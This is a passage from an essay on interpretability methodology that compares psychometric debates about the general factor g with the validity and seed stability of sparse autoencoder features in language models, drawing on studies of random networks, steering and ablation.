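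Arthur Jensen replied to Gould in 1982 that scientists routinely use hypothetical constructs without mistaking them for objects. John Carroll, who had found a general factor in a reanalysis of more than 460 datasets, objected in 1995 that Gould had misunderstood factor analysis and ignored its modern forms. Rotation also doesn't disprove the general factor, because two descriptions can fit the data equally well without either being false. In the earlier example of four correlated tests, oblique rotation removes the general factor but leaves a correlation of 0.5 between verbal and quantitative ability, which still needs an explanation.

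Carroll's reanalysis showed that g is highly repeatable, but Godfrey Thomson had explained in 1916 how a general factor can appear without a general ability. In his model, the mind has a large pool of independent elements, and each test draws on a random share of them. If two tests draw on shares p₁ and p₂, their scores will correlate at about √(p₁p₂) because they have some elements in common. A single factor with loadings of √p₁ and √p₂ would produce the same correlation. Four tests that each use 36 per cent of the pool would correlate at about 0.36 and appear to have loadings of 0.6 on a general factor. Psychologists would find that factor in every large sample, although no single ability affects all four tests.

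Denny Borsboom proposed a stricter standard in 2004. As Freiesleben describes it, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. The general factor in Thomson's model fails this standard. Whether g itself meets it is still disputed, although most psychologists accept g as a coherent way to model the correlations.

Borsboom and colleagues also pointed out in 2003 that a factor found by comparing people need not exist inside any one person. SAE researchers do not face this problem, because an SAE learns from differences between tokens within a single network. But they still have to show that the network uses a feature.

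### Interpretable features in random networks

If people can understand a feature, that may seem to be evidence that the network learned it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in five versions:

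- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the original token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and the original output matrix
- a control that gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation.

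They trained a TopK SAE on 100 million tokens for each layer they studied. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, with 32 features active per token. They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an explanation of each feature and scored it by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens.

On the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the small models, which is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on a billion tokens for a few models and got similar results.

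The published examples help explain the high scores. They include features that follow a single word, which a language model can easily describe. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature is active on the word "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, simulation equipment or sports shoes. Another is active on "papers", including when the word refers to abrasive papers or vehicle documents.

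A random network can preserve such features without learning anything. If its input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix W, the output is WDz, so the sparse code z stays the same even though the directions change. Real layers are not linear, but in toy experiments random nonlinear networks also produced outputs that SAEs could represent sparsely. This happened even when the input was random noise, so some of the apparent structure may come from the network's design.

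Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over distinct tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, and some features activated on many words yet still had accurate explanations. In random networks, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. SAEs may therefore still find learned features in trained networks, but the study shows that a high average interpretability score is not evidence that they do.

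A follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. A BatchTopK SAE whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary one. These directions were only partly random, because the limit still allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees and reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature that was perpendicular to it at the start. Freezing parts of the SAE completely made more difference on some tests. With a frozen random encoder, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

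### Artefacts that repeat

An SAE with a frozen decoder is an extreme example of repeatability without validity. If two runs start from the same random decoder directions and never change them, their dictionaries have a cosine similarity of 1, although neither run has learned any directions from the data. Using a different seed for each run would expose this, because the random directions would then differ.

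Other artefacts would survive a change of seed because they come from the design of the SAE. Suppose a network has two features with perpendicular directions, one for trees and one for pavements, that are equally strong and often active together. If an SAE has only one direction available to represent both, it does best by placing that direction halfway between them. Every run would learn the same "tree by a pavement" feature, whose cosine similarity to each real feature is 0.71, high enough to count as a match for either under the usual cut-off of 0.7.

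Peng and colleagues describe what may be a real case of such blending. In an SAE with 4,096 features, one feature was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Its direction was approximately a sum of directions from an SAE with 131,072 features, which had separate features for these meanings. They offer this as an illustration, and it does not show that the blend recurs across seeds. But a shortage of features could cause the same blending in every run, so a researcher would have to vary the size of the SAE as well as the seed to detect it.

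A psychological questionnaire can produce a factor that recurs in each new sample but reflects how people answer instead of the trait it is meant to measure. If every item asks people whether they agree, those who tend to agree with anything will score high on all of them. Campbell and Fiske wanted researchers to use several methods partly because repeating one method repeats its biases.

### Real features that do not repeat

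Conversely, a feature that fails to repeat may still be real. As the four-test example showed, two studies can report different factors even when they have found the same two-dimensional structure. Jedryszek and Crook's unstable protein features showed no signs of a shared subspace, but independent evidence confirmed what the features detected.

Rare features may also fail to repeat because there is too little data to learn them. Suppose that 64 equally strong features are active on each token, in nearly perpendicular directions. The other 63 together are then about eight times as long as the one of interest. Even a researcher who knew exactly where that feature was active, and averaged those activations after subtracting the overall mean, would get a direction with a cosine to the true one of about

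1/√(1 + 64/n)

for n examples. That is 0.97 for 1,000 examples but only 0.66 for 50. Two such estimates from different texts would have a cosine of about 0.44, so a cut-off of 0.7 would reject a feature that was present in both.

Synthetic experiments in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* support the same conclusion. They built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known features, so any feature an SAE missed was real. The most common feature appeared in about one in 16 vectors and the rarest in one in 300,000. Four SAE designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

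Whether a real feature appears at all can depend on the SAE design as well as on how rare the feature is. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while BatchTopK found only three out of 3,200.

### Three positions on what SAEs should achieve

Some researchers have hoped that SAEs could list every feature in a model, which might let them check, for example, that the model never lies. Paulo and Belrose see the low overlap between seeds as evidence against that hope. They suggest treating feature-finding as a search for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which can be divided further. On this view, two different dictionaries can both be useful even if no true list of features exists.

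Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement on every feature is unlikely, but argue that high agreement is achievable and should be a priority. Explaining thousands of features takes a lot of work, and researchers can reuse the explanations only if the features reappear. Researchers who use methods such as steering and unlearning already assume that their target features are well defined. When a laboratory trains an SAE on private data, outsiders cannot check the features against that data, so agreement between runs is one of the few reasons they have to trust the features.

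Even if a decomposition is merely useful, stability makes it more useful. Single runs are enough for exploration, but claims about causes or safety need to state how stable the features are. Stability also matters to researchers who prefer to study larger circuits, because they build those circuits from features.

Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for SAEs, given their use in steering and oversight. Researchers can compare two runs even though they cannot check features against the true concepts in a language model. However, their definition of identifiability requires only approximate agreement and sets no limit on the error. Almost any two SAEs would pass with a large enough tolerance, so a minimum standard would need to specify a maximum error.

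Paulo and Belrose counted the features that passed a strict matching rule, while Song and colleagues averaged cosines over all features, so the first paper's low overlap and the second's high average can both be correct. The main disagreement is over whether a well-defined set of features exists. Peng and colleagues' theory implies that it does if activations are sparse sums of fixed features, but agreement between runs cannot confirm that assumption by itself.

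How much stability a researcher needs also depends on the claim. To claim that a model has exactly 40 features related to deception, a researcher needs other runs to find the same 40. But a direction that reliably makes a model more polite is useful even if no other run finds it.

### A validity assessment for SAE features

Some interpretability researchers have begun to apply measurement standards explicitly. *Case Study*, an unsigned page on the website Mechanistic Validity, assesses SAE features by criteria from philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and interpretability. It rates the evidence as weak in all five areas. Its overall verdict is "Proposed to Causally suggestive", the lowest levels of its scale, with only the strongest features approaching the second. It also sets out a nomological network for a typical feature:

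| Prediction | Test | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|
| It is active on texts that fit its label | Read the texts with the highest activations | Circular |
| Amplifying it changes the output as expected | Steering | Sometimes |
| Its direction promotes related words | Apply the model's output matrix to it | Sometimes |
| It is inactive on similar texts that do not fit | For "deception", try sarcasm or fiction | Rarely tested |
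| It reappears with other seeds | Match features between runs | Partially |
| It has one role | Look for unrelated uses | Open |

The first test is circular because it checks the label against the same texts the label came from. Automatic interpretability avoids part of this problem when it tests a description on new texts. Several other entries on the page understate what researchers have tested. One lists agreement across training data as untested, but Peng and colleagues have measured it.

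The psychometric rule that low reliability limits validity applies to noisy scores, so the page overextends it by also arguing that low agreement between seeds limits the validity of any single feature. A feature that appears in only one run can still give exactly the same score each time it is applied to the same text, and that score may be accurate. Low agreement does undermine the claim that the dictionary as a whole describes the model.

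*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists instability across seeds as a failure mode of SAEs. It also proposes a single five-dimension framework for evaluating all kinds of interpretability claims, but it still lists the relation between interpretation and truth as an open problem in the field.

### What ablating and amplifying features can show

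Interpretability researchers can ablate a feature, removing its contribution to the activations, or amplify it, whereas psychologists cannot temporarily remove a person's verbal ability. In the best-known example, researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of Anthropic's Claude models, which made the model write about the bridge. In Borsboom's terms, this is direct evidence that differences in the feature cause differences in behaviour, evidence that correlations between test scores cannot provide.

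*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* uses refusal to illustrate the limits of evidence from activations. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, the layer contains information about refusal, but the model may not use it there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested, but the model may have other refusal mechanisms, and the effect may not hold for new attempts to bypass refusal.

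*Case Study* reports that steering works most clearly at about five times a feature's typical activation, and that the output becomes incoherent at ten times or more. The effect at that strength may not show what the feature does at its typical activation.

Ablation can make a component seem more or less important than it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupted singing, while permanent damage to it caused only a temporary loss. The sudden change had upset other circuits that could otherwise work without the region, so the disruption did not prove that the region normally controls singing. In language models, later components can partly compensate when researchers remove an attention head, a part that moves information between tokens, so a head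 may contribute even if removing it has little effect.

Intervening on the activations also may not show which of two sets of axes is better. Suppose one behaviour depends on the direction a and another on a perpendicular direction b. Moving the activations one unit along a changes only the first behaviour. Moving them one unit along (a + b)/√2 changes both by 0.71, so a researcher who measured only the first behaviour would conclude that this direction also works. Measuring both would give a reason to prefer a and b, much as Gray used experiments with drugs and punishment to argue for rotated personality axes.

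RAVEL, a benchmark for editing facts, measures both intended and unintended changes. For example, transferring some feature activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 on this benchmark with at least 160 active features per token. SAEs whose directions stayed near their random starting values scored as high or higher, and those with frozen random directions still scored 0.57 to 0.62.

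One reason may be that RAVEL learns which of tens of thousands of candidate features to transfer. A well-chosen group can produce the right change even if none of its members corresponds to a single concept. To support a claim about one feature, a researcher would need to change that feature alone, keep it within its normal range, and compare the result with the results of equally large changes along other directions.
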